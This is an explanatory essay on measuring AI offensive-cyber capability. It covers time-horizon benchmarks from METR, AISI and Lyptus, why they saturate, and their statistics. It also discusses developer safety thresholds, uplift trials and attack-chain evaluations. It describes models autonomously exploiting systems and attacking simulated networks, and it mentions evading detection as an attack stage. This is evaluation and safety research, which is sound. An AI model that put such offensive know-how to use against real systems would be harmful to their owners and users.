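# New evaluation methods for AI cyber capability after time-horizon benchmarks

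## What a cyber time horizon is and how it is calculated

Governments and AI companies test AI models for cyber capability, which here means the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and exploit them without human help. Since 2025, several groups have reported the result as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour solves about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour, regardless of how long the model itself runs.

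The method produces one number per model and a trend across models. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that two new models had solved almost all of the longest tasks in its cyber suite, so the suite could not put a firm upper limit on their time horizons. Designers of a successor method will face many of the same choices, such as which tasks to set, which humans to compare models with and what success rate to require, and these choices greatly affect the result.

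### The basic terms

A narrow cyber task is a self-contained security problem that tests one or a few skills. AISI has tasks in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), web exploitation, cryptography and vulnerability research, and grades them from "technical non-expert" to "expert".

Most such tasks end in a flag, a string of characters that the designers hide in the target system. A model can normally obtain it only by solving the problem. The format comes from capture-the-flag competitions between human teams. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), for example, tests models on Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from four such competitions. A program compares the model's answer with the correct flag. The model may submit up to three times, and its score is the average over three runs.

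A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and lets it act in a loop. In *Beyond Success Rate*, the tools are a command line, a Python interpreter and a way to submit the answer.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The token budget is the number of tokens a model may process in one attempt before the evaluator stops it.

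A human baseline is the time experts take to do the same task as the AI. Evaluators either time people doing the task or, much more cheaply, ask experts to estimate how long it would take.

### From test results to a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the method for software tasks in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). METR first assembled 170 tasks, ranging from about one second to about 30 hours, and timed people on most of them. Professionals with an average of roughly five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. One very slow person affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. For 21 tasks, METR had no timings and used its researchers' estimates.

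A time horizon depends on whose completion times are used to calculate it. When METR took a small set of problems from its own code, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the staff who maintained that code. The same model would therefore have a time horizon several times longer if measured against the contractors than against the maintainers.

Next, each model attempted each task about eight times. The researchers scored every attempt as a success or a failure, and where a task gave partial scores, they set the pass mark at human performance. They also gave less weight to tasks from large families, so that twenty variants of one problem did not count as twenty independent ones.

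The evaluator then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures by logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how a probability changes with some other quantity. With base-2 logarithms the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log2 h50 − log2 t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h50 is the model's 50% time horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the values of h50 and b that best match the model's results. When t equals h50, the exponent is zero and P is one half, whatever the slope. The time horizon at any other success rate is the value of t at which the curve passes through that rate.

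Suppose a model has an h50 of 4 hours and a slope of 1. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so log2 h50 must exceed log2 t by 1.386. The 80% time horizon is therefore 4 / 2^1.386 hours, or about 1.5 hours. For a second model with the same h50 but a slope of 0.6, the difference must be 1.386 / 0.6, or 2.31, and the 80% time horizon is about 48 minutes. The two fitted curves give the following success rates.

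| Human time for the task | Slope 1 | Slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 88% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 12% | 23% |

Both models have the same headline time horizon of 4 hours. At 80% success, the first model's horizon is nearly twice as long as the second's. But the second model solves 16-hour tasks about twice as often, so an evaluator worried about rare successes on very long tasks would rank it higher.

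The shallower slope is more realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% time horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69 in the formula above. They did not think their data could support time-horizon estimates at very high success rates such as 95%.

The 80% is an average success rate across tasks of the same length. A model that always solves four out of five 16-minute tasks and never solves the fifth would meet the standard. So would a model that solves each of the five on 80% of its attempts, although a user would find the two quite different to work with.

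The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for the model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this on METR's later data, which covered 228 tasks and 26 models, by letting the fitted relation between human time and difficulty bend where the data required it. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere it rose roughly as METR had assumed. On those tasks, a model therefore gets from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. These were software tasks, and in a cyber suite difficulty could level off over a different range or not at all. An evaluator can check by plotting the raw success rates against task length before trusting the fitted curve.

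Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's original procedure, which gives each model its own slope, with one that gives all models a common slope. The common slope predicted held-out results better on nearly every measure they tried. However, it also makes the 80% time horizon the same fraction of the 50% time horizon for every model. The two must therefore grow at the same rate, so agreement between their trends provides no extra evidence.

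### From time horizons to a doubling time

To estimate the trend, the evaluator plots the time horizons of the best models against their release dates and fits an exponential curve, which is a straight line on a logarithmic vertical axis. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. For example, if the best available model's time horizon rises from 30 minutes to 4 hours over 15 months, it has doubled three times, so the doubling time is five months.

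Kwa and colleagues estimated that time horizons on software tasks doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and runs, and refitting the trend line each time. They trusted the trend more than any single model's time horizon, because a suite with unusually hard tasks lowers every model's time horizon but leaves the slope of the line largely unchanged.

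The estimate of each model's time horizon doesn't use its release date, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the growth across models is an empirical finding. METR's trend line fits its data points very closely, but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reanalyses the 15 leading models in METR's data and disputes that their progress has to be exponential. AISI, which fits the same kind of curve to its cyber results, calls it an imperfect model and declines to treat it as a forecast.

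### The move from software to cyber

Sean Peters, a software engineer, was the first to apply the method to cyber, in what he called a hobby project. His *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, from July 2025, combined five sets of tasks, which ranged from terminal commands that an expert would type in under a second to a competition problem that took the fastest team 25 hours to solve. He found that time horizons doubled about every five months. The best models at the time had a 50% time horizon of six minutes, roughly a tenth of what METR had found for software.

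Peters acknowledged that this was rough. Each model had one attempt at each task, and o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored slightly higher than the larger o3, probably by chance. The oldest models could not operate the tools for the capture-the-flag tasks, so he gave them a score of zero there. He estimated most of the human times himself with the help of an AI model, but for Cybench he used the time until the first team in the original competition found the flag. *Cybench* (2024) lists these times, which start at two minutes for the easiest challenge.

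The first team to solve a problem in an international competition is likely to be much faster than the professionals METR hired, and several of its members may have worked in parallel. Using that team's time as the baseline makes every task look shorter and so lowers the time horizon. Peters thought this might explain a large part of the gap between cyber and software time horizons, though he also suspected that models found cyber tasks harder because a wrong step in an exploit often gives them little feedback.

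The follow-up dealt with several of these problems. In November 2025, Peters announced plans with Jack Payne for repeated runs, time estimates from professionals, and two more benchmarks based on real vulnerabilities, because all his longer tasks had come from competitions. The work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, a non-profit in Australia. In a comment on the Manifund grant page, *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, Peters said the published cyber study cost about $70,000, including roughly $10,000 for the experts who took part.

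*Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) reports that Lyptus's 2026 study used seven benchmarks and a new dataset of 291 tasks, with time estimates calibrated by ten offensive security professionals. The time horizon doubled every 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and every 5.7 months for those released since 2024. Two models from early 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, were above both trend lines, with 50% time horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that these two models had a budget of two million tokens per task and that a larger budget lengthened the time horizon considerably.

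Ten professionals were involved, but not every task has a measured time. *Think Fast* (2026), which uses the Lyptus data for a different purpose, has real timings for only 36 of the 127 short command-line tasks it reuses.

The two studies should not be joined into one series. Between them, the best time horizon rose from 6 minutes to about 190, which is five doublings, and the models came out less than a year apart. At the five-month doubling time Peters estimated, five doublings would take more than two years. Models did improve quickly over that period, but much of the jump probably comes from differences in the studies' human times and budgets. Peters stopped his models after 15 or 25 tool calls, which is very few for a long task.

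### AISI's successive estimates

AISI applied the method to its own suite of narrow cyber tasks. It also has cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a multi-step attack, but in May 2026 it had only two, too few to calculate a time horizon.

AISI first published a cyber time-horizon trend in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The length of cyber task that models could complete at a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated a doubling time of roughly eight months and called that an upper bound, so progress might have been faster. The task lengths were all expert estimates.

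AISI dates the eight-month doubling time to November 2025 and says that it held for both the 50% and 80% time horizons. In February 2026, it newly estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the 80% time horizon, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. Over a year, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the earlier rate and about 5.9 at the newer one.

Some of the change may come from the choice of starting date. The newer estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, whereas the published chart behind the eight-month figure goes back to early 2023. The starting date has a similar effect within the Lyptus study, where leaving out the years before 2024 cuts the doubling time from 9.8 months to 5.7. AISI describes the revision as an acceleration, which is compatible with this explanation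 if progress sped up around the end of 2024.

The 4.7-month estimate is based on a small number of models, but it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results for the same period and at the same 80% success rate. Because the two organisations built their task suites separately, this agreement is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on the choice of tasks. It is weaker evidence about the general pace of progress, because both organisations tested much the same succession of models. The two models that then exhausted the suite, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above the 4.7-month trend, and AISI did not know whether they reflected a new rate of progress or a single jump.

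### How to read one result

AISI explains what a time horizon means using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. It estimates that in its own testing setup, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, "so long as they are similar to those in our narrow cyber suite".

That reading depends on several conditions. AISI tests models with a simple scaffold and expects that a better one would raise the score. It keeps the token budget low by current standards so that old and new models remain comparable. The human experts were timed on a little over a third of the tasks, and their times for the rest are estimates that could be too high or too low. The reading applies only to tasks similar to those in the suite, so it excludes most of what an attacker does in a real network, including anything that involves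 a defender.

The time horizon also depends on the chosen success rate. If the slope of the model's curve were 1, a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% would correspond to about 42 minutes at 50%. With a slope of 0.6, it would correspond to about 79 minutes. AISI's 16 minutes and the 3.2 hours that Lyptus reported for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore reflect different success rates as well as different models, tasks and budgets.

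### Why evaluators liked the measure

The time horizon spread quickly despite its many conditions, partly because the alternatives were worse at tracking progress over several years. An ordinary benchmark reports the percentage of tasks solved, which means little to anyone who does not know the tasks. Kwa and colleagues complained that individual benchmarks reached their ceiling ever more quickly and gave no way to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7. On METR's scale, GPT-2, from 2019, has a 50% time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, has one of 110 minutes.

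The method builds on item response theory, which examiners have long used to place students and questions on a common scale, inferring a question's difficulty from who gets it right. METR's main change was to measure difficulty by human working time, which gave the scale a unit. Nguyen and Fithian contrast this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses similar statistics without tying the result to anything outside the tests. The index can combine many more benchmarks, but its points have no everyday meaning.

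Peters saw the purpose of these charts as "legibility". He argued that a policymaker who hears that a model can sustain a six-minute offensive task half the time knows what that means, and can ask what would follow if the figure reached an hour or a day. AISI similarly uses time horizons because they offer a measure of autonomy "from which we can draw trends". It concedes that they predict performance inexactly, since models fail at some tasks people do quickly and complete others that people find hard.

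Those trends reached people outside the field. In April 2026, British ministers wrote an open letter to businesses about AI and cyberattacks. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*, a newspaper article on the letter, reported that AI cyber capabilities were doubling roughly every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The article gave no success rate, token budget or type of task for these figures.

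## How to tell that a time-horizon suite has stopped measuring

To estimate the limit of a model's ability, an evaluator needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) makes this point about METR's software tasks, and it applies equally to cyber. By May 2026, the best models failed almost none of the tasks in AISI's suite. Four things show whether a suite has reached this state: the success rate on the longest tasks, the number of those tasks, the source of their human times, and how much the result changes when the data change.

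### Success on the longest tasks

The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview, with 2.5 million tokens per task, solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI was estimating each model's 80% time horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%. For these two models, that length was longer than any task in the suite.

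The total number of tasks in a suite is a poor guide to how much more capability it can measure. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, breaks down Claude Opus 4.6's results on METR's 228 tasks. The model solved 94% of the tasks that take a person between 16 minutes and about an hour, so its 98% on the 82 tasks under four minutes added almost no information about its limit. An evaluator should instead count the tasks on which the newest model's result is still in doubt. For Mythos Preview, that count was zero among AISI's six longest tasks.

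### Why the fitted curve fails

The fitting procedure finds the time horizon that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. A longer assumed horizon makes every success more probable and every failure less probable, so only failures limit the estimate. If a model never fails, the best-fitting horizon is infinite.

Real results usually include a few failures on short tasks, which cause a different problem. Fitting them makes the curve shallow, so it reaches 50% only at very long task lengths. If a model solves 95% of one-hour tasks and 85% of 12-hour tasks, a logistic curve through those two points gives a 50% time horizon of about 420 hours. If the model solves 90% of the 12-hour tasks instead, the horizon is about 17,900 hours. With six long tasks, one failure changes the success rate by 17 percentage points, so an evaluator could not distinguish 85% from 90%.

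METR found the same effect in its own data. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an experiment that changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve no longer had to be shallow to account for failures on short tasks. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

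When the data constrain the slope this weakly, technical choices affect the estimate. METR's original fitting procedure included a penalty that grew with the square of the slope, a common way to keep estimates from becoming extreme. The penalty made all the curves slightly too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. On 3 March 2026 METR in effect removed it, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The horizons of earlier models, which had many recorded failures, changed less. A Bayesian prior, an assumption about plausible values made before seeing the data, would have a similar influence.

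When a model fails too few tasks, some evaluators have added invented failures. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves problems without writing out its reasoning. The model scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks and the curve no longer fitted well, so the evaluators added ten fictitious benchmarks with longer tasks to get a rough estimate. They disclosed this, but the resulting estimate depends on their assumptions about tasks that nobody had run.

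### What six successes out of six can prove

A perfect record does put a lower limit on a model's success rate, and the limit is easy to derive. Let p be the model's true success rate on new tasks of a certain length. The probability that it solves n of n independent tasks is p^n. A 95% confidence interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its lower end is the value of p at which a perfect record would occur only 2.5% of the time:

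p^n = 0.025, and therefore p = 0.025^(1/n)

For six tasks, this lower limit is 54%. Mythos Preview could therefore have completed all six and still fail nearly half of new tasks of that length. If GPT-5.5's sixth task counts as a failure, the lower limit for its five out of six is 36%.

| Distinct tasks, all solved | Lower limit on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 54% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 17 | 80% |
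| 36 | 90% |
| 72 | 95% |

AISI would have needed 17 long tasks, all solved, to support an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours from those tasks alone. Its fitted curve also uses the shorter tasks, which makes the estimate more reliable only if the curve has the right shape. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of a wider population. Designers choose tasks partly for how easy they are to build and score, so the true uncertainty is larger.

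Repeated runs don't help much here. If a model attempts each of six tasks ten times and always succeeds, the formula with n = 60 gives a lower limit of 94%. That limit is right only if each run is a fresh draw from the population of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian checked this assumption on METR's data. If the runs had been independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been unanimous (all successes or all failures), but 83% were. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More runs give a better estimate of the model's reliability on those particular tasks, but little information about how it would do on other tasks.

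Resampling has the same problem. AISI calculated its error bands by drawing tasks and runs at random from its results 1,000 times, but redrawing from six perfect records can never produce a failure. For a suite near its ceiling, evaluators should therefore report the result of the formula above alongside the usual error bands.

### Who timed the longest tasks

AISI has timed human experts on a little over a third of the suite, but it has only a few timings for the six longest tasks. So human completion times are least certain for the tasks that matter most when measuring a strong model.

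METR reports that 80% of individual timings in its data fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. If AISI's estimates are about as noisy, a task listed at 12 hours could plausibly take an expert anywhere from 3 to 48 hours.

These errors bias the horizons of the strongest models upward, because the tasks listed as longest in a noisy set tend to be ones whose length someone overestimated. METR estimated that correcting for this might shorten the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. A cruder test, which treated every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task, shortened recent horizons by only 10 to 15%, so the long horizons don't depend on a handful of wildly overestimated tasks.

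### Whether the result survives a change in the data

AISI's doubling time passed the stability check described earlier, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. The check covered models before Mythos Preview, and those earlier models failed enough tasks to be measurable. A suite with a stable historical trend may still be unable to measure the next model.

Leaving out models also doesn't show how much the trend depends on the tasks, since every model attempted the same ones. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated time horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same or nearly so. METR attributed the shift mainly to the new tasks, which probably differed somewhat in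 difficulty from the old ones.

An evaluator can run a smaller version of this test on any suite by dropping a group of tasks and refitting. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, most models' 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thought the more likely explanation was that the model is good at the few long optimisation problems among them. A 40% drop for the newest model alone is a strong sign that its horizon depends on a handful of tasks.

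### The same limit in METR's software suite

METR's suite is larger and its longest tasks run to about 30 hours, but it reached its measurement limit at almost the same time. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview and added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

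An earlier sign came in February, when METR added Opus 4.6 with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee pointed out that this left it unclear whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected to talk of a broken chart, arguing that METR's tasks still left plenty of room for improvement if one demanded 80% or 95% success instead of 50%.

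This may well be true for METR's suite, but it would not have helped AISI, whose suite could no longer measure horizons at the 80% level. Measuring at higher success rates also requires far more tasks. A model would have to succeed on 72 distinct tasks without a failure to support a claim of 95% success, and METR says that a 99% horizon would require many very short tasks and would be sensitive to faulty ones.

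### Longer tasks, a low token limit or a different measure

Adding longer tasks helped METR only briefly. In January 2026 it increased its number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Three weeks later, the upper end for Opus 4.6 was more than five times its estimate. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the new suite, compared with 6 of the 14 in the old one.

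Timing people on very long tasks is slow and expensive. Adding 17 tasks of 40 hours each to a suite, with four successful human attempts at each, would take 2,720 hours of expert work, more than METR spent on all the timings for its original study. Raising the longest task from 12 hours to 40 would extend the suite's range by less than two doublings, or about eight months at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. Designers also can't make a long task by stringing short ones together. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work.

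METR staff who replied to the LessWrong post expected tasks to become exponentially harder to build and time. They also expected the tasks to become less valid, since most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not self-contained. One of them wrote that at some point the time horizon in its original form would not be worth maintaining. Another mentioned MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks that METR built with the research group Epoch AI. Models seem to have partly saturated MirrorCode while it was still in development.

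METR nevertheless extended its chart in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results for public models on a revised set of evaluations. The new tasks include some that would take people far longer than the old ones, and their lengths are estimates, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Although these figures are second-hand, they suggest that longer tasks can restore a measurement for a while, but with even more reliance on estimated human times.

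As a stopgap, AISI held the token budget at 2.5 million. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate time horizons. The limit also keeps new results comparable with old ones, which is a good reason to continue the series. But under the limit, models fail partly because they can't finish within it. For example, GPT-5.5 fell short of a perfect success rate on only one long task, and it solved that task reliably with more tokens. A lower limit would produce more failures, but the resulting horizon would be even further from what a well-funded attacker could do.

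The remaining option is to change the measure. METR has partly done this with open-ended tasks that need human judges. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, so models have clear room to improve on that task. In cyber, AISI turned to simulated networks. In May 2026, the better of the two leading models it tested still failed most of its attempts at the harder of two networks.

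A new measure can also stop distinguishing between models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved a newer and better-protected network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The success rate could not rank the two newer models, but cost still could, since the median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

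Combining these responses is probably the most defensible course. An evaluator can keep the low-budget series for the models it still measures, report only a lower limit for the rest, and spend most new effort on a different kind of test. Longer tasks are worth adding where evaluators can time experts on them, but they are unlikely to remain difficult enough for long.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

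Whether time horizons are worth keeping depends on how well the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for models. AISI argues that human baselines are more objective than the alternatives, and they also express results in a unit that outsiders understand. AISI can also cite METR's software results, which show a similar doubling time that changes only slightly when Mythos Preview is included.

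METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy for difficulty-for-models", and how imperfect it is depends on the domain. On METR's software tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty well overall, apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. They also cite METR's attempt to apply the method to questions about videos, where human time had little relation to model success, and work by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Cyber is close to software, so human time may predict difficulty there too, but checking this requires plotting a suite's own success rates against task length.

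Researchers also dispute whether the numbers can show how fast capability is growing. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a 2026 forum essay, argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much, since a small step in score may be a large step in ability or the reverse. If so, a doubling time has no clear meaning. The flat stretch supports this worry for part of the scale, but Nguyen and Fithian partly answer it with a statistical model that gives each AI an ability score based on which tasks it solves. After rescaling, these scores almost match METR's published horizons, so METR's chart seems to track something real about the models, even where the label in hours is doubtful.

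Other critics accept the arithmetic but object to the choice of tasks or people. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and its human comparison group is small and biased. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. He adds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Timing experts better would not answer this objection, because it concerns which tasks are in the suite.

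Longer tasks could make this harder to judge. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect tasks beyond 30 hours to follow the same relation between human time and difficulty as METR's current tasks. Difficulty might level off again or rise steeply, and a procedure that assumes a straight line would not detect either change. Anyone who extends a suite has to establish the relation again for the new tasks, which requires models that fail some of them.

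## Deciding what the replacement has to measure

Evaluators have used time horizons to track progress, compare models and explain the risk to people outside the field. A replacement is unlikely to do all of this equally well, so its designers should first choose which decision the results will inform. A developer may need to decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, a level of capability at which the developer has promised extra safeguards. Defenders want to know what to fix first. Customers and governments compare models, and forecasters try to predict what later ones will do.

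| Decision | Quantity needed | Test that yields it |
|---|---|---|
| Has a model crossed a safety threshold? | Whether the model can bring about the harmful outcome that the threshold describes | Complete attacks on well-protected targets, or a trial with human participants if the threshold concerns help to attackers |
| What should defenders fix first? | How far AI cuts an attacker's costs at each stage | Separate tests of the most expensive stages, including evading detection |
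| Which of two models is more capable? | Difference in success rate or cost under the same conditions | A fixed set of tasks with one scaffold and one token budget |
| What will models be able to do in a year? | A measure that changes steadily over several generations of models | Graded tasks that both old and new models partly fail |

One test can rarely serve all four purposes. To check a model against a safety threshold, the evaluator should try to get the model's best performance by giving it a generous token budget and a suitable scaffold. A comparison needs the same conditions for both models, even if those conditions handicap one of them. A threshold test can also be so hard that every model scores zero until a dangerous one arrives, which would make it useless for forecasting.

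### From a safety threshold to a test specification

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the company's definition of Critical, the highest cyber level in its safety policy. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maintainers) of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

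Much of this wording translates directly into test conditions. Because the vulnerabilities must be unknown, the evaluator can't check the model's answer against an answer key. The exploit has to work on a running copy of the software, so a convincing written description doesn't count. In a test of a complete attack, the instructions can name the goal, such as reading a certain database, but not the weakness, tool or route to use. A simulated network with a planted route therefore tests only part of the definition, because its designers have already devised the strategy.

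OpenAI does not say how many systems are "many", which ones are critical or how well protected they must be, so the evaluator has to decide. Suppose the evaluator lists hardened systems and defines "many" as at least 10% of them. The earlier formula for perfect records also works for failures. If a model fails on all n systems in a random sample, the upper limit on its true success rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). After ten failures out of ten, that limit is still 31%. Lowering it to 10% takes 36 failures out of 36, and the failures count only if the model had a good scaffold and enough tokens.

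On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability for Astra, then unreleased. It cited preliminary evaluations and expert assessments but gave no scores. This is a weaker claim than saying Astra had reached Critical capability, and a developer may have to make it when a model has saturated the test.

Other companies define their thresholds differently. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists those of six member companies. Most describe some version of either a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or a model that carries out a whole attack by itself. Meta's first threshold, the closest to a test specification, requires the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network with best-practice protection, such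 as full patching and multi-factor authentication. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", which nobody could test without first modelling the harm.

The Frontier Model Forum concedes that its members have no shared definition of "significant" help or of "state of the art" security. The thresholds mostly leave out skilled, well-funded attackers, who could do the most damage, although Microsoft's highest level includes them. The Forum doubts that any single test can show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it does not know which combination of tests would. That leaves developers a lot of discretion in judging their own models. They could limit that discretion by writing down, before they run the model, the targets, the token budget and the number of successes that would count as crossing the threshold.

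### Measuring help to a human attacker

The cyber tests described so far give a model a task and leave it to work alone. They don't measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs with the model than without it. Measuring uplift requires a controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign participants to work with the model or with existing tools such as a search engine, then compare the groups' success rates or completion times.

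If 20% of novices complete an attack with ordinary tools and 40% do so with the model's help, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The model's success rate on its own might be 5% or 50%, because people can help a model that is stuck but can also hinder one that would have succeeded alone.

Such trials are expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates p1 and p2 at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many people:

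n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

For 20% and 40%, n is about 79 in each of the two groups. If the attack takes each participant a week, the trial needs 158 person-weeks of work. The participants also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, or the trial will measure the safeguards along with the capability.

A test of autonomous capability can sometimes replace an uplift trial. If a model can complete an attack from a high-level goal, a novice who knows how to start the model can probably use it to do the same. But a model that fails alone may still greatly help someone who can correct its mistakes, so failing the autonomous test doesn't rule out that the model has reached a threshold based on uplift.

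### Testing the steps that cost attackers most

Defenders need to know which part of an attack AI makes easier. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that a company can't tell from a high score on a reverse-engineering puzzle whether to change its defences. Their approach, developed at Google DeepMind, starts from the cyberattack chain, a standard model that divides an attack into seven stages. The attacker studies the target, prepares a weapon, delivers it, exploits a weakness, installs software, sets up remote control and finally carries out the goal of the attack.

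To choose realistic attacks, the researchers drew on incident databases, expert advice and more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat analysts. They settled on seven representative types, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. For each stage of each type, they considered how much time, labour and expertise it takes a human attacker, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. The stages worth testing are those that are demanding now and that AI might make much easier.

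Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work, including 60 to find a vulnerability and 5 to study the target. A model that halves the time needed to find the vulnerability saves 30 hours, while one that does all the work of studying the target saves only 5. But if the attacker can't evade detection and the model can't help with that, the attack will fail either way.

With outside partners, Rodriguez and colleagues built 50 new challenges around these stages. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model long since overtaken, solved 12 of them but none of the 12 hardest. They also found that existing evaluations concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected evading detection and keeping access to a system after breaking in, and this finding has held up better than the test results.

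The method has three weaknesses. The 12,000 cases show what attackers tried with the models of the time, which was often background research or help with scripts. A model that can run a whole attack may change which stages matter, so the selection needs regular updating, as its designers acknowledge. The designers also propose combining the savings into a single weighted score, which can hide a stage that still stops the attack. Their headline results are success rates within a limit of 30 commands, which measure cost only indirectly.

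### The properties of a good test

A new test must be hard enough to measure models more capable than today's best, and AISI's narrow tasks no longer are. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says the company's AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater has an interest in the claim because Armadin sells AI-based security testing, but AISI's results are consistent with it. When the new test launches, the best model should fail some tasks every time and complete others only occasionally.

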